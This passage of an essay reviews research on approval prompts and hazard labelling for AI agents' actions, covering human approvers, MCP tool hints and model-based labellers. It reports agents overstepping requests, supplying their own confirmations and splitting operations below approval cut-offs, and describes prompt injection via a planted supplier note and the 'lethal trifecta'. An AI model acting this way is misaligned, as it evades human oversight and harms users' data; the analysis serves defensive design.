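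Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like a loss of attention, since people don't forget what a command means during a session. But fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because even those who had seen few prompts approved roughly five in six. The results don't show how many testers never looked at the commands and how many looked but didn't recognise the danger.

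Anthropic used this study to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not risking their own projects. People are probably more careful with their own data, but the 13.6% figure would have to improve a great deal to be reassuring.

Many users don't see the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

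### Looking without understanding

Inattention isn't always the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. For example, one program kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 65 of the 71, they did something to evaluate the code beyond running the compulsory check, but in 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 5 of those they had the evidence in front of them but didn't understand what it meant.

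Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Confidence did not reliably indicate success, since participants who had missed a defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

Reviewing code differs from approving a command and allows more time. If reviewers with several minutes and a way to run tests miss most defects, approvers who only glance at a shell command seem unlikely to catch many problems.

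Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to an approval prompt, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays, 20 to each, and every volunteer decided on six harmful and six harmless requests.

 The paper doesn't specify how they assigned people to displays, so the groups may have differed from the start.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
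|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Adding the exact arguments, which comes close to meeting the first requirement, was associated with 14 fewer harmful approvals out of 120 and 2 more false blocks. This evidence is encouraging but weak. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95% interval for the 11.7-point drop runs from about −1 to 24 points, and the true interval is wider because each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful, far more than an approver would normally see, which probably kept the volunteers alert.

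### Whether the action fits the task

Hossain and colleagues built their study around requests that look fine on their own. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient. An approver could read and understand every word of the request without learning that it breaks the user's rule.

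Their fourth display quotes the user's restriction and states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, but the approver has to work out that the two conflict. Compared with the log, which contained the same facts, this display reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether they saw this display or the log.

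In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of developers said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed others. But people who want an action to match the task may still not notice when it doesn't. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions.

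Programs that approve actions also make mistakes. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that auto mode had allowed, it found that the approving model had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

An approval prompt could repeat the user's request. If "Make customer searches faster" appeared directly above "Delete 41,200 customers' records", more people would probably ask why the agent needed to delete anything.

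### Who the literal text is for

One objection to showing the command is that it helps only experts. A shop owner who can't read `DELETE FROM customers` has to trust the agent or refuse, and the command gives them little help in deciding. Showing it may even leave the owner worse off, because clicking "Allow" beneath it formally authorises the deletion. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue that giving users the final approval doesn't make them meaningfully responsible if they can't evaluate what they approve.

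The usual reply is that other readers need the exact text. An auditor can use it to establish what ran without relying on the agent's account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs. An audit comes too late to stop a deletion, but it can help with recovery and reveal repeated deletions by the same agent.

Automated checkers also work from the literal operation. The model behind auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, including the short description attached to each command, so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the model was worse at catching agents that had overstepped. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions,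 but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Caper's model approver also benefits from evidence that many users couldn't interpret.

I think the reply is right about

 auditors and checkers, but it doesn't follow that the command has to fill the user's screen. A log can store it and a checker can read it while the user sees the effect in ordinary words, with the command one click away for anyone who wants it.

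That arrangement makes the user depend on the source of the plain account. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could encourage the overreliance it was meant to prevent. Their volunteers saw correct statements, but when the researchers tested the software that would have to produce such statements, it detected 107 of 120 violations. A user who saw only the summary could not notice the 13 that the software missed.

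A few capable readers can sometimes protect everyone else. In the laboratory study by Felt and colleagues, 20% of participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers hoped such people could warn others through app reviews. This wouldn't work for most commands from agents, because they are often new and only one person sees them. A company could instead send every request to delete live data to an engineer, who would see the command in full.

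### An experiment that would settle more of this

No published experiment appears to have compared a raw command, a diff and a plain summary of the same action. A good one would recruit both engineers and people who use agents but don't program, and assign each person at random to one of five displays:

- the command alone
- a diff or list of changes alone
- an accurate plain summary alone
- the command with the accurate summary
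- the command with a soothing summary

Each participant would review about fifty routine requests, because people are unusually alert in a study where half the requests are harmful. The last request would be either a harmful action or a harmless version of it, such as the same deletion on a test copy, so that the researchers could count harmless actions blocked as well as harmful ones approved without objection. Some harmful commands would show the harm in their text, and others would hide it in a script.

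Researchers could use eye tracking to check whether people looked at the display. After the last decision, they would test comprehension by asking what the action would change, and judgment by asking whether the user had asked for that change. They would have to wait until the end because asking these questions after every approval request would teach people to pay attention.

If 14% of people catch the harmful action with one display and 20% with another, the study would need about 600 people per display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With five displays and two groups, it would need about 6,000 people for the harmful actions alone.

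The most informative test of the requirement to show the literal operation would compare an accurate summary with a soothing one, each shown with the same command. If engineers caught far fewer deletions with the soothing summary, seeing the command would not have been enough to protect even people who can read it.

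## Controlled hazard vocabularies

An accurate summary and a soothing one can describe the same deletion because the writer picks the words. A controlled hazard vocabulary takes away part of that freedom. It has four parts:

- **A closed list.** A writer who finds the listed terms too harsh can't add "streamline".
- **One meaning per term.** If "remove" can mean either deleting a record or hiding it from view, an approver can't tell which the agent will do.
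- **A criterion for each term.** The criterion states which facts oblige the writer to use it.
- **A rule for cases that fit no term.** Without one, a writer may leave an unfamiliar hazard unlabelled, and readers tend to take a missing label as good news.

The criterion for when each term applies probably matters most. If a list contains "irreversible" without one, the writer decides whether a six-month-old backup makes a deletion reversible.

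### Poison labels

Chemical labels are the obvious model. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) explains that it was designed to resolve differences between countries' definitions, which meant that the same substance could count as flammable in one country but not in another.

Under the GHS, a measurement fixes the phrase. For poisoning by mouth, this is usually the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. reachonline.eu's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* reproduces the cut-offs in EU law, and a companion page from reachonline.eu gives the phrase for each category:

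| LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Category | Phrase on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | Fatal if swallowed |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | Toxic if swallowed |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | Harmful if swallowed |

A manufacturer whose weedkiller has an LD50 of 200 mg/kg has to print "Toxic if swallowed", even if it would prefer "harmful". Each phrase also has a code, and codes can be combined. The United Nations' *Codification of hazard statements* (2021) lists H300 + H310 as "Fatal if swallowed or in contact with skin".

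Many products are mixtures that nobody has tested as a whole. FAO's *Assigning hazard categories* explains that manufacturers then work out the category from the ingredients. The formula is

100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = sum of (C ÷ ATE) over the toxic ingredients

where C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture and ATE, the acute toxicity estimate, is usually its LD50. Suppose a liquid is 10% an ingredient with an LD50 of 100 mg/kg and 90% water. Then 100 ÷ ATE(mixture) = 10 ÷ 100, so the estimate for the liquid is 1,000 mg/kg. The pure ingredient is "toxic" and the diluted one is "harmful".

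The boundaries are partly conventional. A substance with an LD50 of 300 mg/kg is "toxic" and one at 301 is "harmful", although the difference is far smaller than the measurement error. The UN system also has a fifth category for an LD50 between 2,000 and 5,000 mg/kg, and a guide from California State University, Dominguez Hills lists looser grounds for using it, such as signs of a significant effect in humans. EU law omits this category, so a substance at 3,000 mg/kg can need a warning elsewhere but not in the EU.

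Commands are harder to label this way. The GHS classifies hazards from a substance's intrinsic properties, so a laboratory can measure the substance once and the label will be right for every bottle. The effect of a `DELETE` depends on the database it runs on, so software would have to measure it again for every operation.

### Signal words and simplified English

The American standard ANSI Z535 defines the signal words at the top of safety signs. "Danger" means that a hazard will cause death or serious injury if it is not avoided, "warning" means that it could, and "caution" means that it could cause minor or moderate injury. Choosing a word requires judging likelihood and severity, so two careful engineers might label the same machine differently.

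A fourth word, "notice", covers matters unrelated to injury. Deleting 41,200 customer records injures nobody, so under ANSI's criteria it would rate only a "notice", which ranks lower than the warning for a lid that might pinch someone's finger. Designers who borrowed these words for agents would need to write new criteria, and readers who knew the words from factory signs might still apply the old ones.

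ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals, also controls ordinary words. Its dictionary has about 900 approved words, generally with one meaning each. "Follow" means "come after", so writers must tell mechanics to "obey" an instruction. Writers may add technical nouns and verbs from their own field. An agent's descriptions would need the same exception, but it would also permit mild words such as "prune" and "clean", which are genuine technical verbs.

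Simplified Technical English uses "caution" for a risk of damage to equipment, while ANSI uses it for a risk of minor injury. Each standard gives the word one meaning, but a reader who works with both has to remember which one a manual follows.

### How readers take official words

A writer can apply a definition correctly and still mislead readers who have never seen it. Research on signal words, much of it by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues, has generally found that lay people consider "danger" the most serious but don't reliably rank "warning" above "caution", which is nearly a synonym in everyday English.

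EU guidance on medicines uses "common" for side effects that occur in 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 patients, and "rare" for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The systematic review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 people taking statins estimated the risk of side effects. Their average estimate was 34.2% when the risk was described as "common", compared with 8.1% when it was given as the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%.

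The estimate for "rare" was therefore at least 180 times the official frequency. The numbers led to a more accurate estimate, but at 2.1% it was still at least 21 times the official frequency.

*Risk communication in clinical trials* reports the reverse task, in which participants read a frequency and chose the word for it:

| Frequency | Official word | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Very common | 56% |
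| 1 in 40 | Common | 49% |
| 1 in 200 | Uncommon | 29% |
| 1 in 4,000 | Rare | 24% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Very rare | 42% |

On average, 40% chose the official word, and random guessing would give 20%. At 1 in 200, 45% chose "common".

Redefining the words to match how people use them may not fix this, because people may not use them consistently. Readers who see "common" think of about a third of patients, yet nearly half of the people who see 1 in 200 call it "common". The two studies had different participants, so they don't prove that anyone contradicts themselves, but they suggest that a designer can't simply look up what a frequency word means to the public.

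Printing the number next to the word only partly helps. In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, 1,003 adults in England judged the descriptors that the European Commission recommends, which pair a word with a number. Of these adults, 45% thought they were likely or very likely to get a "common" side effect, although the term covers a risk of at most about 1 in 10.

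The words also affect decisions. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* pooled seven comparisons with 532 observations and found that verbal descriptions had a larger effect than numbers on people's hypothetical decisions about whether to take a medicine.

If approvers react like patients, they would wrongly block actions whenever a graded term such as "moderate data loss" sounded worse than its official meaning. Unlike patients, approvers may see the same term many times a day and could learn its definition. Even so, it seems better to describe the kind of harm in words and give the amount as a number.

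### Stating the hazard to an agent

Programs as well as people read hazard statements. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used 600 scenarios to test agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the harm arises only from the combination of facts on different pages. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists the session as a 40 °C hot tub, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but neither page contains a warning about the booking.

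Ten configurations of general-purpose models carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user's instruction included one sentence that put the two facts together, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Qwen3.8-Max, without extended reasoning, fell from 91.6% to 10.9%. The same configurations completed over 90% of harmless versions of the tasks, so they weren't avoiding harm by doing nothing. Claude and GPT models did harm in at most 3.6% of runs even without the sentence, but for three of their five configurations this was partly because they left many harmless tasks undone.

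The sentence's effect depended heavily on where it appeared. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without extended reasoning, the rate of harm was 78.0% with no warning, 57.6% with the sentence in an email on the screen, and 7.4% with the sentence in the user's instruction. Two agents trained specifically to operate screens barely used the sentence even when the user supplied it.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a general reminder to check the screen for anything that would make the action unsafe. The reminder reduced harm only from 77.6% to 55.5% on a new run of the same DeepSeek model.

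The sentence that worked so well gave Mei's condition and the temperature of the water, without using a hazard term. The general reminder, like a bare "caution", left the agent to find the problem. This offers some support for requiring specific facts in hazard statements. But whoever writes the statement must already have noticed the conflict, which is the hard part. The agents were also deciding on their own actions, and an automated approver judging another agent's request might react differently.

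Warnings about money were less effective than warnings about safety. When budget limits, such as no tour above £250, replaced the safety limits, the DeepSeek model exceeded the user's stated limit in 61.0% of runs without extended reasoning and 38.5% with it. A spending limit therefore needs software to enforce it.

### A vocabulary for agents' actions

A vocabulary for agents could look like this, with the 30 days as an arbitrary example of a cut-off:

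| Term | Criterion | What the description must add |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss | The operation removes data, and nobody will be able to restore it | Number of records or lines |
| Recoverable loss | The operation removes data, but all of it remains in a copy from which someone has restored data in the past 30 days | Number of records or lines, and the age of the copy |
| Outside disclosure | Someone outside the organisation will be able to read data that they couldn't read before | Number of recipients and records |
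| Spending | The operation commits the organisation to a payment | Amount |
| Effect unknown | Software couldn't establish whether one of the criteria above holds | Which criterion, and why |
| No listed hazard | Software checked every criterion and none holds | Nothing |

In the database example, software would count the matching rows, query the backup system and find no copy. It would then produce the description "Permanent loss: 41,200 customer records", so the agent would not have to choose between "tidy up" and "delete".

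The term for the same command changes with its effect. On a test database that developers refill from the live one every week, the term is "recoverable loss". If a backup exists but nobody has ever tried to restore it, the term is "effect unknown", and the description still shows the row count. If a tested backup from last night exists but 14 customers have changed their addresses since, the description needs two terms, a recoverable loss of 41,186 records and a permanent loss of the 14 customers' address changes.

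An action labeled "No listed hazard" may still be unsafe. For example, shutting down the company's website for a day loses no data, discloses nothing and commits nobody to a payment. The list would need a term for outages, and its maintainers would learn of other gaps only from experience. The UN revises the GHS about every two years for similar reasons. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) reports that the latest edition added the concept of global warming potential.

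Cut-offs are less reliable for agents' actions than for poisons, because an agent can choose the size of a batch, while dividing up a poison doesn't change its LD50. A company might require a person's approval only for losses of more than 1,000 records. Engineers often delete large numbers of rows in batches to keep the database responsive, and an agent doing this could delete all 41,200 in 42 batches without reaching the cut-off. The software should therefore add up the losses over the whole task.

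### A file that stays while its contents go

Suppose a support team keeps its complaint notes in an 1,800-line file, and an agent replaces all the notes with one line, "See the new system". The file keeps its name and location. Did the agent delete the file or modify it?

"Modify" is technically defensible, since the file still exists and Git would list it as modified. But the notes are gone, just as they would be if the agent had deleted the file, so "modify" is as misleading here as it was for the customers table.

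Counting lines is not a reliable way to decide when an agent must say "delete". If the word were required whenever an edit removed more than 90% of a file's lines, the one-line stub would count as a deletion, but so would re-indenting a whole file, because a diff lists every re-indented line as one line removed and another added. Software can ignore spaces when it compares two versions, but translating a file into French would still count as a deletion. The rule would also miss an edit that kept only 200 of the 1,800 lines, because it removes about 89% of them.

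The vocabulary sketched above contains neither verb, so nobody has to choose between them. Its criteria depend on whether anyone can restore the old notes. If no copy exists, replacing them with the stub is a "permanent loss" of 1,800 lines, as deleting the file would be. If the team had saved the current version in Git and routinely restored files from it, either change would be recoverable. The stub's text doesn't affect the classification, because the software has to find the notes in the new system before it can count them as safe.

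A strict reading of "permanent loss" leads to some unnecessary warnings. For example, re-indenting a file that has no copy permanently destroys the old version, even though nobody would miss it. Software could avoid most of these warnings by saving a copy before it overwrites any file and testing that it can restore the copy, which is often easier than finding the right word for the hazard.

### The hints in the Model Context Protocol

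Agents already have a small hazard vocabulary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which an agent's software, the client, uses tools that other programs, called servers, provide. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on 28 July, lets a server attach optional annotations to each tool. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference for programmers, defines four yes-or-no hints:

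| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates (if false, it only adds things) | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | True |

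The second and third hints are meaningful only for tools that aren't read-only, so there are ten distinct combinations.

A client that follows the defaults treats any unlabelled tool as able to destroy things and reach the outside world, so a missing label counts as a warning. The meanings of the hints are less firm than the defaults. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) call the hints a "basic risk vocabulary" and point out that "external" might mean outside the company's network or merely outside the user's machine, depending on where the server runs.

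The contrast between "destructive" and "only adds things" classifies the stub correctly. A tool that can overwrite a file does more than add, so its server should mark it as destructive, like a tool that deletes files. But the hint describes what the tool might do and stays the same for every call, so correcting a typo carries the same hint as erasing 1,800 lines. A tool that runs any database command is destructive whether the agent uses it to count the old customers or to delete them. The server's developer can improve on this by offering a separate read-only tool for queries.

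Some serious actions look mild in these terms. Paying an invoice arguably only adds a transaction, so a developer could in good faith mark a payment tool as non-destructive. It would then have the same four values as a tool that posts comments on a public website. A tool that only deletes old customers by date would count as idempotent, because a second call with the same date would find nothing left to delete. The maintainers' post gives "Safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client might use that hint, which is true but doesn't describe the effect of the first call. No hint covers the number of records, the amount of money or whether a backup exists.

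According to the same post, clients mostly use the hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation, and none displays them in the approval prompt. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In March, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open, including one called `secretHint`. The maintainers suggest asking what a client would do differently because of each new annotation. By that test, a company needs separate terms for "permanent loss" and "recoverable loss" only if it wants clients to respond to them differently, for example by stopping to ask a person about the first but allowing and logging the second.

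A hint about one tool also can't describe a combination of tools. The post cites what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in content it will read and get it to send the private data out. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the agent also has one that sends messages. A term defined by an action's effect, such as "outside disclosure", would apply when the agent sends the message, if the software could trace where the data in it came from.

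## Who assigns the hazard term

Even with a closed list and clear criteria, a person or program has to decide whether a criterion is met. In the vocabulary described above, software did this by counting rows and querying the backup system. A designer could instead leave the decision to the agent, the developer who made the database tool, or a second model with no part in the task. These assigners differ in the information they have and in whether they would benefit from a mild term.

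| Assigner | Information it has | Reason to prefer a mild term |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | The task, the command and the files it has read | Approval becomes more likely |
| The maker of the tool | The tool's code, but not the user's data or the details of a particular call | Alarming labels may put users off |
| A fixed rule in software | The exact operation and any facts the software can query | None, though the company that wrote the rule may want fewer prompts |
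| An independent model | Whatever the designer passes to it | None, unless its training rewards letting work through |

In the database example, the agent knows the command but has to look up the number of rows. The toolmaker knows the tool can delete rows, but may have written it years before this database existed. A fixed rule can take into account both the 41,200 rows and the missing backup if someone has connected it to the backup system.

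### Labels that app developers write themselves

Some of the best evidence about self-assigned labels comes from Apple's App Store. In December 2020 Apple began requiring developers to declare what data their apps collect and why, choosing from 32 data items and six purposes. Apple says it doesn't verify the answers. Developers also have a reason to understate their data use. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites research showing that labels disclosing sensitive data reduce demand for an app.

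In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps automatically and compared what each one sent over the internet with its privacy label. They found violations in 3,423 apps (67%). In 3,281 apps, the label left out data the app collected; in 1,628 it gave a wrong purpose, and in 677 it listed only some of the purposes. Many labels had more than one of these faults.

The researchers chose apps whose code requested sensitive data or whose labels conflicted with their privacy policies, so the share across the whole store is probably lower. However, when they compared their software with a manual check of 81 apps, it had found only 61% of the violations that people found, though 89% of the violations it reported were real.

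Much of this looks like carelessness. Most apps include code from other companies, for example to show advertisements, and the label has to cover what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues found labelling guides for 18 popular third-party components, and 14 of the guides were incomplete, wrong or vague. One component collected precise locations from 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare location data, so a developer who followed it in good faith published a false label. An agent that assigns a hazard term to a script it hasn't read can make the same kind of mistake.

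Other errors are harder to excuse. In 347 cases, developers declared "App Functionality" as the purpose of data that the app used for advertising. Xiao and colleagues suspect that some developers wanted the collection to seem more acceptable, and that others carelessly count almost everything as functionality. Either way, the closed list still let developers choose the mildest entry that arguably fitted, and an approval-seeking agent would probably do the same.

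The mildest label is "Data Not Collected". *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) reports that 41.8% of labelled apps used it. The researchers didn't test the apps, but they thought it likely that many developers had picked this label only because Apple required one. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites a smaller study of 1,759 apps, in which 80% of the apps with this label contained at least one tracking component, although a component's presence doesn't prove that it sent anything.

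If an agent had to fill in a hazard field before it could continue, "No listed hazard" would be the quickest answer, so only software, not the agent, should be able to select it.

### Whether to believe a tool's own hints

In the Model Context Protocol, hints are labels that toolmakers assign to their own tools. When the protocol's designers first discussed them, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The resulting compromise was the rule against trusting hints from untrusted servers. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page in the protocol's programming reference, adds that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on such hints.

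This leaves open which servers to trust. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, most clients treat every installed server as equally trusted. A user who installs a calendar tool therefore accepts its maker's account of what is dangerous, probably without realising it.

Trust matters only for hints that a tool is safe, though. If an unknown developer marks a tool as destructive and the client accepts the label, the user sees at most an unnecessary prompt. If the same developer marks a tool as read-only and the client skips the prompt, the user could lose files. A designer can therefore let toolmakers and agents make a hazard term more severe, but not less. Users will see some extra prompts when toolmakers or agents are overcautious, but a self-interested assigner gains nothing from this rule.

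Many toolmakers assign no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Each server had hints on all of its tools or on none of them, which suggests that labelling depends more on a developer's habits than on a judgement about each tool. Coverage seems to vary with the sample, since *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that hints were widely used among 98,291 tools on remote servers.

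From a sample of the protocol's official registry, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *When Neither Side Confirms* that 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own, though the margin of error is wide (43% to 88%). They also found that a destructive hint did not change the default behaviour of 39 of 41 popular open-source clients, because those clients either asked about every such call anyway or never asked.

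They then paired the destructive tools in their sample with the 25 clients that are finished applications, and found that 60.7% of the pairs would run without anyone's approval. If every client asked for approval unless the tool's hints declared it safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their makers labelled read-only or non-destructive, so the policy could not lower the share further unless those labels were corrected. Across all 41 clients, the remaining share would be at least 10.6% if the count included tools that the researchers' search had missed.

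The policy would also tire users with more prompts. Among tools that the search flagged as potentially destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Some tools refuse to delete anything unless the call includes `confirm=true`, but the agent can add that parameter without asking anyone. Yao and colleagues estimate that 8.9% of destructive tools have no stronger safeguard than this kind of confirmation. When they asked agents to delete a note from a test server with this safeguard, the model supplied the confirmation itself on all five clients that let the call through. The user had requested the deletion, so no harm was done, but the confirmation gave no further evidence of the user's approval.

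### A model that reads the tool's description

An independent model's task does not depend on getting the action approved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how accurately such a model can assign consequence labels to tools.

Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and selected 120 for the evaluation, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool by type of action (read, delete, send, spend and so on), by how sensitive its data is, and by whether it affects other people, money or the physical world. They agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was .88 for the type of action. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, was .89 for the other two labels.

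The model, Claude Sonnet 5, received the same definitions. Yan used 20 of the tools to refine its instructions and the other 100 to test it. It gave the same set of action labels as the human consensus for 69.0% of them, and the same main action for 90.0%. It matched the consensus on data sensitivity for 77.8% and on effects beyond the user for 86.9%. A representative sample of tools would probably have been easier for the model to label.

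To measure the practical effect of these errors, Yan simulated a user who had forbidden one category of action, taking each category in turn. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring low-confidence labels to a person reduced the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The improvement was small because the model was usually confident when it was wrong, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold.

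The model also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels when it classified each one ten times. The labels for ten clear tools never changed. A company that relied on such a model could require approval for a tool one day but not the next, so it should at least store each label and reuse it.

The model and the annotators had only a tool's name, its description and the list of inputs it accepts. The annotators' close agreement therefore shows that people interpret these texts alike, but not whether the texts are true. If a tool named and described as `archive_customers` actually deleted the customers, the annotators and the model would presumably all agree on the wrong label. Yan didn't test misleading descriptions and concludes that the model isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

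A description can become misleading by accident, for example when a developer changes the code but forgets to update the description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to update code and descriptions together and to disclose any behaviour that modifies data. A model that labels a tool from its description repeats the toolmaker's mistakes as well as any lies. Like the protocol's hints, the model's label also applies to the whole tool and stays the same for every call.

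Access to the code seems to help. Yao and colleagues had two models read the source code of sampled tools and decide whether each tool was destructive, with a third model settling disagreements. Two people later checked 60 of the tools. They felt sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. The models had labelled the other five destructive, but the people considered them reversible or harmless. Such errors cause false blocks, which usually do less harm than silent passes. However, answering a yes-or-no question is easier than choosing a full set of labels, and even a model that reads the code couldn't learn from it that this particular database has no backup.

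### What people do with correct categories

Yan also studied how people use consequence categories when the labels are correct. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

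One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose in advance whether to allow, forbid, or be asked about actions in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approving every action | Review by a model | Rules by category |
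|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between the rules group and the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants late and placed them all in the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, but the results were similar without them.

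Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them. If these participants had approved overreach prompts at 40.3%, the rate in the group that decided everything, about 95 of their 245 overreach actions would have run. That is 39%, almost the same share as in that group, so the difference in protection came from how readily people approved prompts.

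The reason isn't clear. People who set a rule may feel that they have already taken precautions, but the participants who received these prompts had also chosen to be asked, and may have differed in other ways. Some of the overreach was arguably welcome, since almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. But even excluding that action, the approval rates are 61% in the rules group and 32% in the group that decided everything.

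The results can't show whether plain terms protect people better than soothing ones, because every group read the same plain descriptions, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet". Nobody read a milder version such as "Tidy up old work documents", and Yan suggests varying the wording in future experiments. Yan also assigned each action to its category beforehand, so no assigner could get a category wrong.

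Many participants approved overreach even when the assistant described it accurately and plainly. Of the 107 people the assistant asked about permanently deleting the timesheet, 45 agreed, although nobody had requested the deletion. They might have been more careful with a real timesheet. Across all three groups, participants approved about half of the overreach they were asked about.

A correct hazard term blocks an action only if someone has decided in advance that it should. Every action in the private-information category was overreach, so forbidding the category would have stopped all of it without blocking any requested work. Only 10 of the 35 participants forbade it, but the participants couldn't have known what would happen that day.

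### Whether a fixed rule removes the agent's discretion

Fixed rules vary widely in what they examine. Yan tested a simple rule that looked for action words in a tool's name and description. It found the exact set of labels for 43.3% of the 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. Yao and colleagues searched source code with rules that relied partly on tool names and descriptions. In a close check of 40 projects, the search had missed 83% of the destructive tools. Rules like these depend on the toolmaker's choice of words, unlike a rule that counts the affected rows and queries the backup system.

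If a rule of the second kind assigns the term, the agent can't replace "permanent loss" with something gentler. The agent still has some discretion, because the rule classifies the operations it receives, and the agent decides how to divide the work into operations and which programs carry them out.

As with the customer deletion in 42 batches, splitting the work can keep each operation below a cut-off, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company's software attaches the term "bulk change" to any operation that alters more than 500 records, then asks a person to approve it. An agent has to add spaces to 1,200 customers' phone numbers to make them easier to read. If it updates them all at once, the software attaches the term and asks for approval. If it updates three sales regions of 400 customers each, one at a time, the software does neither. The phone numbers end up the same, and the agent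 may have gone region by region only because the task list was organized that way.

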